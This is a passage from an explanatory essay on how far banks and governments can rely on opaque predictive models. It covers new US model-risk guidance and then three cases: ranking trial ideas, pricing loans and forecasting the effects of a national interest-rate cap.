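American bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to check a model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it. According to the guidance, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models than examining the theory behind them. It also recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model to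 a new use.

The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI. The lender's network outputs only a probability of default, so it appears to be covered, but a chatbot that answered officers' questions about customers probably wouldn't be. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

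### Three uses for a model

How much anyone should rely on an opaque model depends on whether somebody has tested it for the intended use, how quickly people would notice and undo a mistake, how good the alternatives that people can understand are, and what the decision-maker owes the people affected.

Ranking ideas for a trial is an easy case. Suppose the lender has 50 ideas for payment reminders, ten of which would work, and can test only five. If it picks at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one that works. If each of the model's top five has a 40% chance of working, this rises to about 92%. If the model is useless, the lender loses very little, because the trial will show that the reminders don't work. The lender doesn't need to understand the ranking, and customers have no obvious claim to an explanation of why it tried one harmless reminder before another. It should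 still choose one or two ideas at random, in case the model consistently ranks a certain kind too low. It should also have people check that none of the ideas could hurt anyone during the trial.

Pricing a loan requires much more. The lender has plenty of evidence about defaults, but the price itself affects whether people repay, and a customer who gets a bad price may pay it for years. The lender could reasonably let the network set prices within the range it has already charged if a randomised trial shows that the network does better than the best readable model, and if the lender keeps testing each new version and can give customers accurate reasons. If the lender can't give accurate reasons for a rejection, American law rules out using the network for that decision. If the improved scorecard does nearly as well, the lender should use it instead, because the network's small advantage is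 unlikely to justify the extra checking.

Choosing a national policy is the hardest case. Suppose an opaque model predicts that capping the interest all lenders may charge at 20% would reduce hardship. The model's data comes mostly from times and places with different rules, and lenders and borrowers would respond to the cap. The government would see only one outcome, perhaps years later, and couldn't easily tell what would have happened without the cap. Voters are also entitled to argue about the reasons for a law, which they can't do if the only reason is a model's forecast.

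The government could still use the model to find consequences that its economists had missed, such as a rise in illegal lending, and then look for evidence of them elsewhere. Sometimes it can also test a policy in stages. In the late 1990s, Mexico introduced cash payments to poor families in some randomly chosen villages before others, which let researchers measure their effects. A government could introduce a cap region by region in the same way, and rely more on the model if it predicted the early results correctly. A central bank's interest rate can't be tested this way because it applies to the whole country at once. In that case, people should give the model's forecast little weight unless they can find independent support for it, though the economists' own models may deserve little more.
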